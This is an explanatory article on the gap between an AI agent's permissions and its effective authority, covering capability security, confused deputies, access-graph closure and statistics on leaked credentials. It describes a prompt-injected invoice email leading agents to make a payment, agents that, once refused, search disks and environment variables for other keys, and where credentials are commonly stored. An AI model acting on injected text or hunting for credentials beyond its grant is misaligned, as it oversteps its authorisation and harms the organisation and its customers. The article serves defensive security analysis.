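# Ambient authority and transitive access: what an AI agent can reach beyond its permissions

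## What is the difference between permission and authority?

In computer security, a program's permissions are the operations it may perform on things it can access directly. Its authority is every effect it can cause, directly or through other programs, services or people. Researchers drew this distinction for operating systems decades ago. It has new importance now that companies run AI agents, because people usually describe an agent by its permissions, but the damage it can do depends on its authority.

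An AI agent is a program built around a language model. The model reads a task and any other material the program supplies, then writes text. Some of that text consists of tool calls, which are short structured messages that name an operation, such as reading a file or sending an email, and fill in its details. Ordinary software around the model carries out the operation and returns the result, and the loop repeats until the task ends. Most services reached through tool calls require a credential, meaning a password, key or token, before they act. A token is a string of characters that a service issues to a program so that the program doesn't need to hold anyone's password, and very often the service will accept it from whoever presents it. Many tokens have a scope, which limits what they can be used for, such as reading one calendar. Cloud platforms, which rent out computers and storage,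 group permissions into named sets called roles, and a user, machine or service that takes on a role gets every permission in the set. A principal is anyone or anything that can hold permissions, including a person, a program or an agent.

A coding agent might be allowed only to read a repository, the folder in which a team keeps its source code, and to answer a developer's questions in a chat window. It cannot change a file, run a program or open a network connection. But if the developer pastes its suggested fix into the code and an automatic process publishes the new version, the agent has changed what the company's customers see. If one of the files contains a working database password, the agent can repeat the password in its answer, and anyone who reads the answer can use it. If the agent also has a tool that fetches web pages, it may be able to send the password out of the company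 without anyone's help.

### Bob, Alice and the web server

*Paradigm Regained* (Miller and Shapiro, 2003) gave the two words their present technical meanings. A program's permissions determine what it may do to objects it can access directly. Its authority covers the effects it may cause, both on those objects and on objects it can access through permitted interactions with other programs. Miller and Shapiro adapted the distinction from an older one between de jure and de facto transfer.

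In their example, a program called Alice has permission to read `/etc/passwd`, the file in which a Unix system lists its user accounts, and a program called Bob does not. But Alice is allowed to send messages to Bob, and uses them to send copies of the file's text. Bob therefore has authority to read the file, though neither program has broken a rule or exploited a bug.

*Robust Composition*, Miller's doctoral thesis (2006), retold the example with writing in place of reading and gave three conditions for Bob to write to the file through Alice. Bob must have permission to talk to Alice, Alice must have permission to write to the file, and Alice must choose to write whatever Bob asks her to. An administrator can look up the first two conditions in the system's settings, but not the third, which depends on Alice's behaviour. For the coding agent, the developer plays Alice's part. A developer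 who checks every suggestion line by line leaves the agent with much less authority than one who pastes suggestions unread, even though the agent's permissions are the same.

The distinction has proved hard to teach. In August 2026 Nicol (2026), in *Permity*, complained to cap-talk, a mailing list on capability-based security, that the two words are nearly synonyms in ordinary English. Alan Karp replied with the example of a web server that stores the text of a home page in a file. Only the administrator and the server have permission to read the file. When a visitor asks for the page, the server uses its own permission to read the file and shows the visitor its contents. The visitor therefore has authority to see what is in the file without having permission to read it. Someone who looked only at permissions would wrongly conclude that the owner could safely keep secrets there.

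Karp also concluded that a principal's authority changes when a service it calls starts to behave differently, even if its permissions stay the same. Reviewing an agent only at installation can therefore miss later changes in its authority. Suppose an agent is allowed to submit requests to a ticketing system, and six months later another team sets up that system to act on certain tickets without human approval. The agent can now trigger those actions on its own, although its permissions have not changed.

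The web server is meant to show the page to strangers, and most useful services give their users authority over things on which the users hold no permission. Authority becomes a problem when it goes beyond what anyone intended. Rob Meijer gave the list an everyday example. If he lends a friend his car, the friend gains authority to drive Meijer's pregnant wife to hospital, which Meijer intends, but also to drive the car into the canal, which he does not intend and has no technical means to withhold.

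List members still dispute the words. Matt Rice would prefer "ability" in some cases, because "authority" suggests that somebody authorised the effect. Mark Miller, the Miller cited above, thinks the words are fine but that people miss the distinction. He also objected that even list members equate authority with reachability. A chain of permissions from Bob through Alice to the file shows that Bob might be able to affect the file, which gives an upper bound on his authority. Whether he can depends on what Alice does. Miller's definitions were informal. *Permission and Authority Revisited* (Drossopoulou, Noble and colleagues, including Miller, 2016) later proposed formal ones for a small object-oriented language.

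The meaning of much practical advice depends on whether it refers to permission or authority. In 1975, Saltzer and Schroeder set out the principle of least privilege, which tells designers to give each program only the privileges its task needs. Miller and Shapiro find it unclear whether this means least permission or least authority, and they call the difference enormous. The read-only coding agent does well if the principle means least permission, but may do badly if it means least authority, depending on what the files contain and who acts on the agent's answers.

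### Permission depends on the frame of reference

Miller and Shapiro also claim that permission is relative to a frame of reference, while authority is the same in every frame. A frame of reference, in their sense, is a boundary between a base system, which makes the rules, and the programs that run on it, which can act only within those rules. Computers stack such systems. An operating system is the base for a database server, which is in turn the base for the queries people send to it.

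Suppose a payroll clerk uses such a database. The operating system's rules give her no permission on the file that stores the salaries, since only the database server may open it, but the database's rules let her read the salary table. Whether she has permission to read the salaries therefore depends on which layer's rules we consult, and another layer might add a third answer, but she can find out what a colleague earns regardless. Her access is indirect at the operating system level, because she reaches the file through another program, and is an ordinary permission at the database level.

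An agent usually sits in several frames at once. The software around the model offers it a menu of tools, and the menu may well be read-only apart from one tool that runs commands for testing. The operating system treats those commands as the developer's own and lets them do whatever the developer's account may do. If the machine is in the cloud, the platform may have assigned it a role with permissions of its own. "The agent has read-only access" can be true of the repository tool and tell a reviewer almost nothing about the other two layers. The effects that the agent can cause don't depend on which layer the reviewer happens to inspect. (They do change over time, as Karp's point about behaviour shows. Authority is invariant only across levels of description.)

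### Ambient authority and capabilities

A program often has far more authority than its task needs. Miller and Shapiro give the example of Solitaire, which only has to draw in its window, respond to clicks and perhaps save a game to a file. On an ordinary desktop, it runs with all the authority of the person who started it. It could search that person's email for information to sell while the operating system worked exactly as designed.

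Solitaire has this power because of the account it runs under. Ambient authority is authority that a program exercises just by naming a target, because of where it runs or whose account it runs under. Miller, Yee and Shapiro, in *Capability Myths Demolished* (2003), describe it as authority "exercised, but not selected, by its user", though they use "authority" more loosely in that paper, for a subject's ability to access a resource. They compare it to a world with doors but no keys, where a door opens for anyone entitled to enter. Unix files work this way. A program asks the system to open a file by name, without presenting a credential, and the request succeeds or fails.

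Two Unix commands show the alternative. Both of them copy the contents of one file into another:

`cp foo.txt bar.txt`

`cat < foo.txt > bar.txt`

In the first case, the shell (the program that interprets typed commands) passes only the names of two files to the program `cp`, so `cp` has to open the files itself. Because the user could have typed any names, `cp` must be able to read and write every file that the user can. Miller and Shapiro conclude that even the least authority `cp` needs to do its job includes all of the user's authority over files.

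In the second command, the angle brackets make the shell open both files before `cat` starts, the first for reading and the second for writing. `cat` then receives two file descriptors, which are small numbers that refer to the open files and work only within that process, so it doesn't need the file names. On a real Unix system, `cat` still runs with all of the user's authority, but this task requires only the two open files, and the copy would still succeed if the system removed the rest of that authority.

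What `cat` receives comes close to being a capability: an unforgeable reference that both designates an object and permits its use. A file name designates and doesn't permit. A password permits and doesn't say what to use it on. With a capability the two cannot come apart, so a program that wants another program to work on a file has to hand over access to that very file, and has to have such access in the first place. File descriptors fall slightly short, as Miller and colleagues explain, because processes pass them to each other over channels that Unix guards with an access control list, a list of who may use a resource, and not with further capabilities. (In AI research "capability" usually means something a model is able to do. "Skill" is a safer word for that.)

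Most of an agent's tool calls work like `cp`, in that the model writes a file path or web address as text and the software around it supplies the right to use it. Access tokens don't solve this problem, because a token is more like a key than a capability. Someone can hold a key without knowing which door it fits, or know of a door without having its key. Miller and colleagues warn that a program that tries all its keys on a door until one works risks being turned against its owner. An agent that is refused access and then searches the disk for another credential is doing much the same thing.

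### The confused deputy

The standard account of how ambient authority goes wrong is *The Confused Deputy* (1988), a short memoir by the programmer Norm Hardy. Hardy says the story is nearly true, with inessential details changed, and that it happened about eleven years earlier at Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers.

Tymshare kept a compiler in a directory called SYSX. Anyone who ran the compiler could name a file to receive debugging output. Later the staff wanted statistics on how people used the programming language, so they had the compiler write these to a file called STAT, also in SYSX. They gave the compiler a "home files license", which let it write to any file in SYSX, its home directory. The company's billing records were also there, in a file called BILL. A user learned that name and gave it to the compiler as the file for debugging output. The operating system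 let the compiler open BILL for writing because it had the license, and the debugging output overwrote the billing records.

Hardy then asks who was to blame, and it is hard to say. The compiler could have refused to write to any file in SYSX, but some people had legitimate reasons to send output there, and the directory was not yet called SYSX when the programmers wrote that code. It could have refused BILL by name, but SYSX held other sensitive files and would acquire more. The code was correct until someone added the licence. Hardy concludes that the compiler ran with authority from two sources, the user who had started it and the licence, and had no way to specify which one to use for a given file.

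Tymshare's fix was a new system call that let a program switch between its two "hats". Some programs soon turned out to need more than two, and file access was not the only kind of authority. In a capability system, the compiler would hold a capability for STAT, and the user would pass it another for the debugging file. A user without a capability for BILL could not pass one, and typing the file's name would have no effect.

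In these terms, the user had no permission to write to BILL but had the authority to destroy it. On cap-talk, Nicol proposed defining a confused deputy by a mismatch between permission and authority. Miller replied that a confused deputy is one of many forms of excess authority, in which a participant has more authority than intended. Miller's wording is more useful, because Karp's visitor shows the same mismatch and nobody has been harmed.

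An agent that reads untrusted text while holding its user's credentials is in the same position as the compiler. It acts with the user's authority, but strangers wrote some of the text that steers it. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) describes a case in which a user asks an agent to summarise the invoices in an inbox. One message contains text that requests a payment. The agent hands the request to a second agent that deals with finance, without passing on the restriction that the job was read-only. The payment tool receives a valid credential and pays. It can check who is calling, but it can't tell that the request came from a stranger's email.

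The same paper describes three differences from Hardy's case. The agent's decisions are probabilistic and depend on its prompt, whereas the compiler followed fixed code. The chain of authority runs through people, operators, several agents and services. The hostile request arrives inside a document, an email or a tool's response, while Hardy's user typed a file name into a field meant for file names.

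A formal test for confused deputies appears in *A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security* (2026). Let R be the set of pairs (s, t) such that principal s has permission to access resource t. An agent's action on a target is a confused-deputy case when

(user, target) ∉ R and (agent, target) ∈ R,

where the user is the authenticated person who started the task. The paper's example is an employee who asks an agent to show everyone's salaries. The employee may not open the personnel database, the agent may, and the agent obliges. The condition fits Hardy's compiler well. It fits the invoices less well, because the user there may be fully entitled to make payments, in which case the first half of the test fails and the formula finds no problem. To catch that case one would have to put the author of the email in the user's place, and so one would have to know whose words led to the action.

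With a language model, this is hard to know. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection* (2025), points out that language models do not inherently distinguish instructions from data, and suggests treating an agent as an "inherently confusable deputy". *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) adds that developers generally do not train models to question the authority of whoever prompts them.

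Capabilities would therefore help an agent less than they would have helped Hardy's compiler. Miller and colleagues say that removing ambient authority makes it possible to avoid confused deputies but does not guarantee it, because the program must still track which authority is for which purpose. A compiler can do this in a few lines of fixed code, but in an agent the job may fall to the model. A stranger can then persuade the agent by email to use its existing access to the company's bank account, even though the email grants no access.

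## How is reachable authority computed?

To compute what an agent could reach, an analyst first lists the items that matter, such as repositories, tokens, mailboxes and accounts, and the rules by which control of some items gives control of another. One rule might be that anyone who can read a certain repository can use the token stored in it. Drawing the items as points and the rules as arrows produces an access graph. The closure of an agent's starting items is everything the agent could control after applying the rules repeatedly until they add nothing new.

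The procedure for finding it is short:

1. Mark every item the agent holds at the start.
2. Go through all the rules. If every condition of a rule already had a mark when the round began, mark the item that the rule gives.
3. Repeat step 2 until a whole round adds no marks.

In symbols, let S₀ be the set of starting items, and write P → c for a rule that gives item c to anyone who holds all the items in P. Each round computes

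Sₖ₊₁ = Sₖ ∪ {c : some rule P → c has P ⊆ Sₖ},

and the closure is the first Sₖ that equals Sₖ₊₁.

The process always stops, because the list of items is finite and marks are never removed. Loops in the graph are harmless because marking an item twice changes nothing. *Versioned Transitive Dependency-Closure Binding and Operation-Time Effect Governance for Agent Skills* (2026) uses a similar record of visited items to trace what an agent's add-on packages depend on. The order of the rules doesn't affect the result, because a new mark can satisfy a condition but never make one fail. Rules containing "unless" would break this. Cloud policies have many exceptions, so the analyst has to determine whether each arrow exists before marking begins. Automated logical reasoning is available for this.

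### A nine-item example

Suppose a company gives a coding agent access to only one repository. Someone has left a deploy token in it, and the token controls the pipeline that automatically builds and publishes the company's software. The pipeline runs under a cloud role that can read the customer data and open a company mailbox. Anyone who controls the mailbox can reset the password of the company's account with a supplier. Resetting the password of its bank account requires both the mailbox and a particular phone.

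| Round | The agent uses | The agent gains |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | repository | deploy token |
| 2 | deploy token | pipeline |
| 3 | pipeline | cloud role |
| 4 | cloud role | customer data, mailbox |
| 5 | mailbox | supplier account |
| 6 | everything so far | nothing |

The agent reaches seven of the nine items in five rounds, and the procedure ends after the sixth round adds nothing new. The agent cannot reach the phone because no rule leads to it, and it cannot reach the bank account without the phone. A review of the agent's grants would have listed only one item.

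If the same agent also gets a tool that reads the phone's text messages, the phone and the repository together bring in the bank account in round five, and the agent reaches all nine items. An agent that held only the phone would have a closure of one item, because the phone opens nothing by itself. We can't judge how dangerous a grant is without knowing what else the agent holds or can get.

The plain closure treats the supplier account, five steps away, the same as the token, one step away. An analyst could attach probabilities to the rules or limit the number of steps, but the basic procedure does neither. The result also depends on how finely the analyst divides the items. "Mailbox" may mean permission to read messages, to send them, or both, and only reading matters for a password reset. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (2026) avoids this ambiguity by defining an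 agent's "effective authority" as the set of operation-resource pairs that the agent can cause its surrounding system to carry out, directly or through a credential or tool server within reach. In the example, "read the mailbox" and "send from the mailbox" would then be separate items.

### Rules with two conditions, and the running time

An ordinary arrow connects only two points, so it can't represent the bank's rule. For such cases, *Scalable Privilege Analysis for Multi-Cloud Big Data Platforms* (2025) uses hyperedges, which are connections that join more than two points. The closure procedure needs no change, because step 2 already checks whether all of a rule's conditions have marks.

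People who study online accounts often use these rules. *User account access graphs* (2019) introduced a way to model all of a person's accounts, devices, keys and documents in one graph, to find weak points and ways the person could get locked out. *Evaluating the Influence of Multi-Factor Authentication and Recovery Settings* (2024), which applies such graphs to real accounts, treats a login with several factors as an "and" and account recovery as an "or". The "and" gets the highest security score among its parts, since an attacker has to get through all of them, while the "or" gets the lowest.

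In the closure, an "or" is represented by two rules that give the same item. If the bank also let customers reset their password through the mailbox alone, we would add the rule "mailbox gives bank account", and the agent would reach eight items without the phone, even though the login page still requires a second factor.

A naive version of the procedure can be slow on a large graph. Every round reads every rule, and there may be almost as many rounds as items, so the work can grow with the square of the graph's size. The faster method gives each rule a counter of unmet conditions, which starts at its total number of conditions, and gives each item a list of the rules that have it as a condition. When an item is first marked, we lower the counter of each rule on its list by one. When a counter reaches zero, we add the rule's result to a queue of items to mark. We read each item's list at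 most once, so the running time is proportional to the total length of the rules.

If we write the cloud role's two results as separate rules, the example has seven rules with eight conditions in total. For the agent that starts with the repository, the method lowers a counter seven times. The bank rule's counter drops from two to one when the method marks the mailbox, and it stays at one.

Van Gelder (1995), in *Linear Time Unit Resolution for Propositional Formulas*, describes this method for a problem in logic and calls the general type of problem "inductive closure". Researchers on formal grammars and databases had linear-time methods for equivalent problems in the 1970s, but some people still believed that the logical version needed quadratic time. Van Gelder's method stays linear when new rules are added partway through, so if somebody finds another password in the repository, the analyst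 can add a rule and continue from the existing marks.

The effect of removing access is harder to compute. If the repository contains the mailbox password as well as the deploy token, the agent's closure is the same seven items as before. But if the company then stops the pipeline from using the cloud role, the agent keeps five items (repository, token, pipeline, mailbox and supplier account), whereas without the password in the repository it would have kept only three. *ResidualAuth* (2026) proves more generally that graphs of delegated access with the same closure can give different results once someone revokes part of the access. To clean up after an incident, a company therefore needs the graph as well as the list of what the agent could reach.

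### When the graph itself changes: the take-grant model

In the nine-item example the rules stay fixed while the agent works through them. Real systems also let people hand rights to each other and create new files and accounts, so the graph changes with use. The take-grant model, developed in the 1970s, describes such changes. Its points are either subjects, which can act, or objects, which are passive, like files. An arrow from x to y lists the rights that x has over y, such as read, write, take and grant. Snyder (1980), in *Theft and Conspiracy in the Take-Grant Protection Model*, gives four rules for changing the graph, and in each of them x must be a subject:

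- **Take:** if x has the take right over y, and y has some right over z, then x can acquire that right over z.
- **Grant:** if x has the grant right over y and some right over z, then x can give y that right over z.
- **Create:** x can create a new subject or object and have any rights over it.
- **Remove:** x can give up any of its rights over y.

Snyder shows that a subject can use a grant right to obtain rights as well as give them away, if the other subject cooperates. Suppose a has the grant right over c, and c has a right over b that a wants. First a creates a new object d, with take and grant rights over it, and gives c the grant right over d. Then c grants its right over b to d, and a takes that right from d. Each step obeys the rules. Bishop concludes in *Theft of Information in the Take-Grant Protection Model* that when two subjects cooperate, it doesn't matter which of them holds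 the right over the other, or whether that right is take or grant.

Lipton and Snyder (1977), in *A linear time algorithm for deciding subject security*, showed how to work out who can acquire which rights in graphs that contain only subjects. As Snyder later restated their result, p can acquire a right over q exactly when some subject already has that right and a path of take and grant arrows, pointing either way, connects p to that subject. (If p wants several rights over q, different subjects may supply them.) The test searches the starting graph in time proportional to the number of points plus the number of arrows. Jones, Lipton and Snyder (1976), in *A Linear time algorithm for deciding security*, had already given a linear-time test for graphs that also contain passive objects, where the direction of some arrows matters. Both tests need only the starting graph, even though users may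 create as many new items as they like and the possible sequences of steps are endless.

The test assumes that every subject cooperates. Snyder also worked out when a subject could obtain a right that none of its original owners ever granted to anyone, and called this theft. An owner may still take other steps that help the theft, and Snyder explains that it could have been tricked into taking them.

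### Acquiring a right and acquiring a copy

*The Transfer of Information and Authority in a Protection System* (Bishop and Snyder, 1979) distinguishes two ways of acquiring information, because someone who fails to get a right may still get the information. In a de jure acquisition, the user gets it through direct authority within the system. In a de facto acquisition, the user gets it without necessarily having that authority, usually with other people's help.

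Their example has three users. Baker and Charlie can both read and write a shared mailbox file, and Abel has the take right over Baker. Charlie copies a private file into the mailbox, perhaps believing that only Baker will see it. But Abel has used the take right to gain read access to the mailbox, which was a de jure step, and now reads the copy. Abel has acquired the contents of Charlie's file de facto, although the system's records still show that Abel has no rights over that file.

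Bishop and Snyder add four rules for such flows. In "post", which covers Charlie's use of the mailbox, one user writes to a place that another reads. In "pass", a go-between reads from one place and writes to another. In "spy", a user reads from someone who is reading something else. In "find", a user writes to a go-between, who then writes the material to its destination. Each rule adds a dashed arrow to the graph to show where information could flow. A linear-time test again determines whether one point can get information from another. Two passive objects in a row block the flow because neither can move the data to the other.

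A copy is in some ways less useful than a right to access the original, because it may be incomplete or wrong and doesn't reflect later changes. These limits do little to protect customers whose records an agent has seen in somebody's email. The agent can't alter the database, but it can pass on what it has read, and nobody can revoke its knowledge of the contents.

In Bishop's account, a dashed arrow stands for information only, so nobody can use it to take or grant anything. In Miller and Shapiro's model, plain data is limited by knowledge and not by permission. A program can have any number it can work out, even someone's private key, and this is harmless because data never gives access. Passwords and tokens break this separation between information and access, because a service that accepts a token from whoever presents it turns the information into access. *SMS Goes Nuclear* (2021) builds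 a graph of online accounts on this conversion, in which personal details visible in one account serve as credentials for the next. A closure for agents therefore needs a rule that take-grant lacks, which is that whoever reads a working credential gains its rights. The first rule in the nine-item example is of this type, and it is why read-only access to a repository can end in control of a supplier account.

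### What Harrison, Ruzzo and Ullman proved

Researchers developed take-grant in response to a discouraging theorem by Harrison, Ruzzo and Ullman (1976). *Protection in Operating Systems* models a computer's permissions as a table with a row for each subject and a column for each object. Each cell lists the rights the subject has over the object. A protection system consists of a finite set of rights and a finite set of commands. A command checks whether certain cells contain certain rights and, if they do, carries out a fixed series of operations. The six possible operations are entering or deleting a right and creating or destroying a subject or an object.

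A command leaks a right if it enters that right into a cell that did not already contain it. A configuration (the table at a given moment) is safe for a right if no sequence of commands starting from it can leak that right. The theorem is that no algorithm can correctly determine, for every protection system, configuration and right, whether the configuration is safe for the right.

The proof shows that commands can imitate any computer program by having them imitate a Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer, which reads and writes symbols on an endless tape of cells. Each cell becomes a subject that owns the next one, and a right that the subject holds over itself stands for the symbol in the cell. Another right marks the machine's position and current state. A separate command imitates each kind of move, and when the machine runs past the last cell, a command creates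 a new subject. The right that stands for the machine's final state leaks exactly when the machine reaches that state, and no algorithm can predict for every machine whether that will happen. Harrison and colleagues also point out that the problem is undecidable even for a single, suitably chosen protection system.

The theorem shows that it is possible, and in Miller and Shapiro's words "depressingly easy", to design a set of rules for which the question of who might gain access to what is undecidable. It doesn't show that this is true of every set of rules, though people often read it that way. Miller and Shapiro call that reading a misunderstanding and cite three protection systems that researchers had proved decidable. Harrison and colleagues gave an algorithm for systems in which each command performs only one operation, though they thought such systems "not terribly realistic". They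 also showed that the problem becomes decidable if no command can create anything, but remains extremely hard in general. Bishop reports that if commands can't delete anything, the problem is decidable when each command tests for only one right, but undecidable in general when commands may test for two.

The bank rule in the nine-item example also tests for two things, but the closure is still easy to compute because the list of items never grows and no mark ever comes off. An agent that can open new accounts or issue new tokens doesn't fit such a list exactly, so the analyst has to represent everything it might create with a few general items. This keeps the calculation fast but makes the graph less precise.

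In *The Foundational work of Harrison-Ruzzo-Ullman Revisited*, Tripunitara and Li found mistakes in two of the original paper's side results, but not in its main theorem. They also argue that the original definition of a leak is odd, because it counts a right that someone deletes and later restores to the same cell. They prove that safety is also undecidable under a more natural definition, which counts only rights that were missing from the cell at the start.

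### Why the answer is "no" or "maybe"

The closure and the take-grant tests use only the arrangement of permissions. Miller and Shapiro call the result an arrangement-only bound, and observe that it implicitly treats every program as hostile, willing to do anything its permissions allow if this helps somebody reach the target. If an item lies outside the closure even under that assumption, no program in the graph could bring it in, whatever it did, and the analyst can answer "no". If an item lies inside, the analyst can only answer "maybe", because, as with Bob and Alice, the outcome depends on what the programs along the way do. *Are You Still the Agent I Authorized?* (2026) computes an "escalation closure" for agents that gain permissions as they work, and likewise notes that this closure may include permissions that no actual run would make active.

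An analyst who knows how some of the programs behave can compute a tighter bound. If the pipeline publishes code only after a second person has approved it, and the agent cannot give that approval, then the rule "pipeline gives cloud role" doesn't hold for the agent acting alone, and the agent's closure shrinks from seven items to three. Miller and Shapiro call this a partially behavioural bound. They argue that researchers who ignored such checks wrongly "proved" that capability systems could not enforce some basic policies, including withdrawing rights already given. Harrison and colleagues had allowed for behaviour in a crude way. They suggested that before testing whether a right is safe to give away, one should delete from the table any subjects trusted not to pass it on.

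The tighter bound is only as reliable as our knowledge of behaviour. If a reviewer approves everything without reading it, the missing rule applies again and the closure returns to seven. Since text from strangers can steer a language model, it seems wiser to treat the model as hostile and tighten the bound only with checks it cannot bypass through persuasion.

### Credentials that nobody has traced

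Even a "no" answer is reliable only if the graph contains every rule. Suppose one of the repository's settings files holds a string that looks like a key, and nobody at the company remembers what it is for. The key might no longer work, or it might open the company's account with its phone provider, where anyone who logs in can read text messages. If it does open that account, the graph lacks a rule, "repository gives phone", and the agent can reach all nine items, including the bank account that the earlier calculation ruled out.

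If the analyst leaves the key out of the graph, "no" means only "not by any route we know of". If the analyst assumes the worst and draws an arrow from the key to everything, every item becomes a "maybe" and the company learns nothing from the calculation. The 2024 work on recovery settings had a smaller version of this problem. Not every email account that people had named for recovery could be examined, so all of them were given the lowest security score. That precaution is sensible when the unknown account opens one other account, but it works badly for a key that might open anything, and worse for a repository with dozens of such keys. It is better to find out what the key opens. Many services give their keys a recognisable format, so the analyst can often work out whom to ask.

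## How common are working credentials in code and configuration files?

Scanners find strings that look like credentials in a large share of software projects. Many never were credentials or no longer work, but the ones that do work often stay usable for years. GitGuardian's *The State of Secrets Sprawl 2026* (2026) reports at least one apparent credential in 5.6% of the public code repositories the company monitored in 2025, and in 32.2% of internal ones. GitGuardian sells leak-detection tools, so independent figures are preferable where they exist.

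A stray credential is a working credential that a program can read but does not need for its task. A revoked key does not count, because it does not extend what an agent can reach.

### Where an agent comes across credentials

Many of the files a coding agent can read under the developer's account hold credentials, because the developer's other programs need to read those credentials.

One common place for credentials is in environment variables, which are named values that a program receives when it starts. Trend Micro's *Unleashing Chaos* traces them to a 1979 version of Unix. By default, a program passes a copy of its variables to every program it starts (its child processes). If a developer's terminal holds a key to the company's payment service, an agent started from that terminal also holds the key, as does every command the agent runs. The command `printenv` prints all the variables.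 Projects often keep such values in a plain text file called `.env`, which the application loads when it starts. On a cloud machine, the platform may also supply workload credentials without a file.

Command-line tools have their own settings files. Amazon's cloud tool, for instance, keeps its keys in `~/.aws/credentials`. The shell also keeps a history file of the commands people type, including any passwords in them.

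Deleting a credential from a file may not get rid of it. Git, which most teams use to track changes to their code, keeps earlier versions, so a key that someone saved and later deleted is still in the repository's history. Wiz, a cloud security company, looked at 50 AI companies and found verified leaks at 65% of them. According to ITPro's *GitHub is awash with leaked AI company secrets* (2025), many were in deleted copies of repositories and in snippets that developers had shared. The same problem can happen in container images, which package a program with the files it needs. Docker, the best-known container system, builds an image in layers that each record the changes from one step, so if one step adds a key and a later step deletes it, the key remains in the earlier layer.

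Agents have added new places where credentials are stored. The Model Context Protocol (MCP), introduced in November 2024, is a standard way to connect language models to outside tools. The user lists the tool servers in a configuration file, and each server may need a credential for the service it connects to. GitGuardian points out that the setup guides for popular servers often include instructions to put the key directly in that file.

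Some agents also write credentials to disk themselves. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, asks the user before it runs an unfamiliar command. If the user chooses to always allow the command, Claude Code saves its exact text in a settings file, including any password it contains, according to Lakera's *Your AI coding assistant just shipped your API keys*. In *37 Credentials in a JSON File I Thought Was Just Config*, Christian (2026) describes opening a Claude Code settings file to fix an unrelated mistake and finding 37 credentials in plain text.

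An agent may look in these places without malicious intent. Bitwarden, which sells a password manager, warns that an agent without a credential may print the environment variables, search the project for `API_KEY`, or open the Amazon file, much as a developer would.

### How researchers find credentials and test them

The simplest way to find credentials is pattern matching, in which a scanner searches for the formats that particular services use for their keys. Live keys for the payment company Stripe begin with `sk_live`, and keys for bots on the messaging service Telegram consist of a number, a colon and a string of letters and digits. Passwords that people make up have no such format, so pattern matching can miss them.

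To catch credentials without a known format, scanners often test how random a string looks. The usual measure is Shannon entropy,

H = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ,

where pᵢ is the share of the string's characters that are character i. The string "aaaaaaaa" scores 0 bits. "password", in which only the s occurs twice, scores 2.75, and eight different characters picked at random score 3. The test therefore barely separates a short random password from an ordinary word. It works better on long keys, but software is full of other long random strings, such as file checksums and session numbers, which are not credentials.

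The third method is to ask the service whether the key works, with a request that changes nothing. For an Amazon key, the request just asks which account the key belongs to. Demir, Vekaria and colleagues (2026), in *Keys on Doormats*, show how much this step matters. They searched the landing pages of about ten million popular websites with TruffleHog, an open-source scanner, and then tested the matches for 14 services. Some of their results were:

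| Service | Pattern matches | Working keys | Share working |
|---|---|---|---|
| Telegram | 219 | 186 | 85% |
| Stripe | 654 | 277 | 42% |
| Amazon Web Services | 1,515 | 283 | 19% |
| GitHub | 1.9 million | 119 | under 0.1% |
| All 14 services | about 2 million | 1,748 | 0.09% |

A count of pattern matches includes false alarms and keys that no longer work, as well as working keys. The pattern for GitHub keys matched almost any string of 40 hexadecimal characters, so nearly all of its matches were never credentials. The failed Stripe and Amazon matches were mostly well-formed keys that somebody had already revoked or replaced.

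Testing can miss working credentials. Demir and colleagues found 557 types of credential but could confirm only 14 of those types, so they call their total a lower bound. GitGuardian reports 1.3 million credentials that it cannot test, and rates 17,000 of them as critical on its own risk scale. An outside researcher can't test the password of a database that accepts connections only from inside a company's network, but an agent running inside that network can use it. A key that does pass the test may open only a practice account with no real data. GitGuardian puts about 10% of working credentials in this low-impact group.

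### What the studies have counted

GitHub is the largest host of public code, and the first large study of leaked secrets there was *How Bad Can It Git?* (2019), by Meli, McNiece and Reaves. They scanned new public commits (saved sets of changes) for nearly six months and also searched a snapshot covering 13% of open-source repositories. SC Magazine's *Paper leaked authentication secrets rampant across GitHub* (2019) reports that they found leaked secrets in more than 100,000 repositories, with thousands of new ones appearing each day.

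Dahlmanns, Sander and colleagues (2023), in *Secrets Revealed in Container Images*, report that the earlier study found secrets in about 3.5% of four million repositories. Their own study examined 337,171 container images from Docker Hub, the largest public collection, and from 8,076 private collections that anyone on the internet could reach. After they removed test keys, 8.5% of the images contained secrets. The secrets included 52,107 private cryptographic keys and 3,158 keys for online services. To see whether people were using the private keys, they scanned the internet and found 275,269 machines that relied on 740 of them to prove their identity. Docker Hub offers no full list of its images, so the researchers used search terms to find them, and the 8.5% applies only to the images they examined.

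GitGuardian counted 28.65 million new secrets in public GitHub commits in 2025, 34% more than in 2024. Commits grew by about 43%, so secrets per commit fell slightly. These totals depend a good deal on how GitGuardian filters out false alarms. *The State of Secrets Sprawl* originally gave 23.8 million for 2024, but the company has since improved its filters and reprocessed its older data, lowering that figure to about 21 million. *API Secrets Should Never Become Tokens in the LLM's Vocabulary* (2026) describes the original figure as a vendor measurement and not a census, which seems right for the newer figures too.

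The gap between public repositories (5.6%) and internal ones (32.2%) matters more for agents, since most companies' agents work on internal code. GitGuardian attributes the gap to developers taking less care when they don't expect outsiders to see their code. But the internal repositories presumably belong to GitGuardian's customers, and companies that pay for leak detection may differ from those that don't.

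Counts of working keys alone are much lower. Security researcher Luke Marshall ran TruffleHog on about 5.6 million public GitLab repositories and found over 17,000 live secrets, according to NHI Mgmt Group's *GitLab Breach*. That is about one for every 330 repositories. Demir and colleagues confirmed 1,748 working keys on 9,804 websites, about one in a thousand of the sites they examined.

Even a low rate of working credentials can give a lot of access. The 119 working GitHub tokens in that study gave access to 9,720 repositories, 4,270 of them private. One token gave access to 3,496 repositories, and some gave access to none. In the access graph, one key can therefore add thousands of items to an agent's closure while another of the same type, found in the same way, adds none.

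Repository scans also miss credentials that enter a program only when somebody builds or publishes it, and these may reach the public website. Of the exposures that Demir and colleagues found in JavaScript, the code that web browsers run, 62% were in files that build tools had assembled. *Secrets That Survive Everything* (2026), which examines such credentials, cites a count by the security company Intruder of about 42,000 exposed tokens in roughly five million web applications. An agent with access to the build system or the finished files could find such credentials even in a project whose repository contains none.

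Files written for agents also contain working credentials. In 2025, GitGuardian found 24,008 distinct secrets in MCP configuration files on public GitHub and confirmed that 2,117 of them (8.8%) worked. It doesn't say how many files it searched, so the rate per file is unknown. Radware's *The New .env* reports hundreds of public projects with live credentials in the instruction files that set a project's rules for coding agents.

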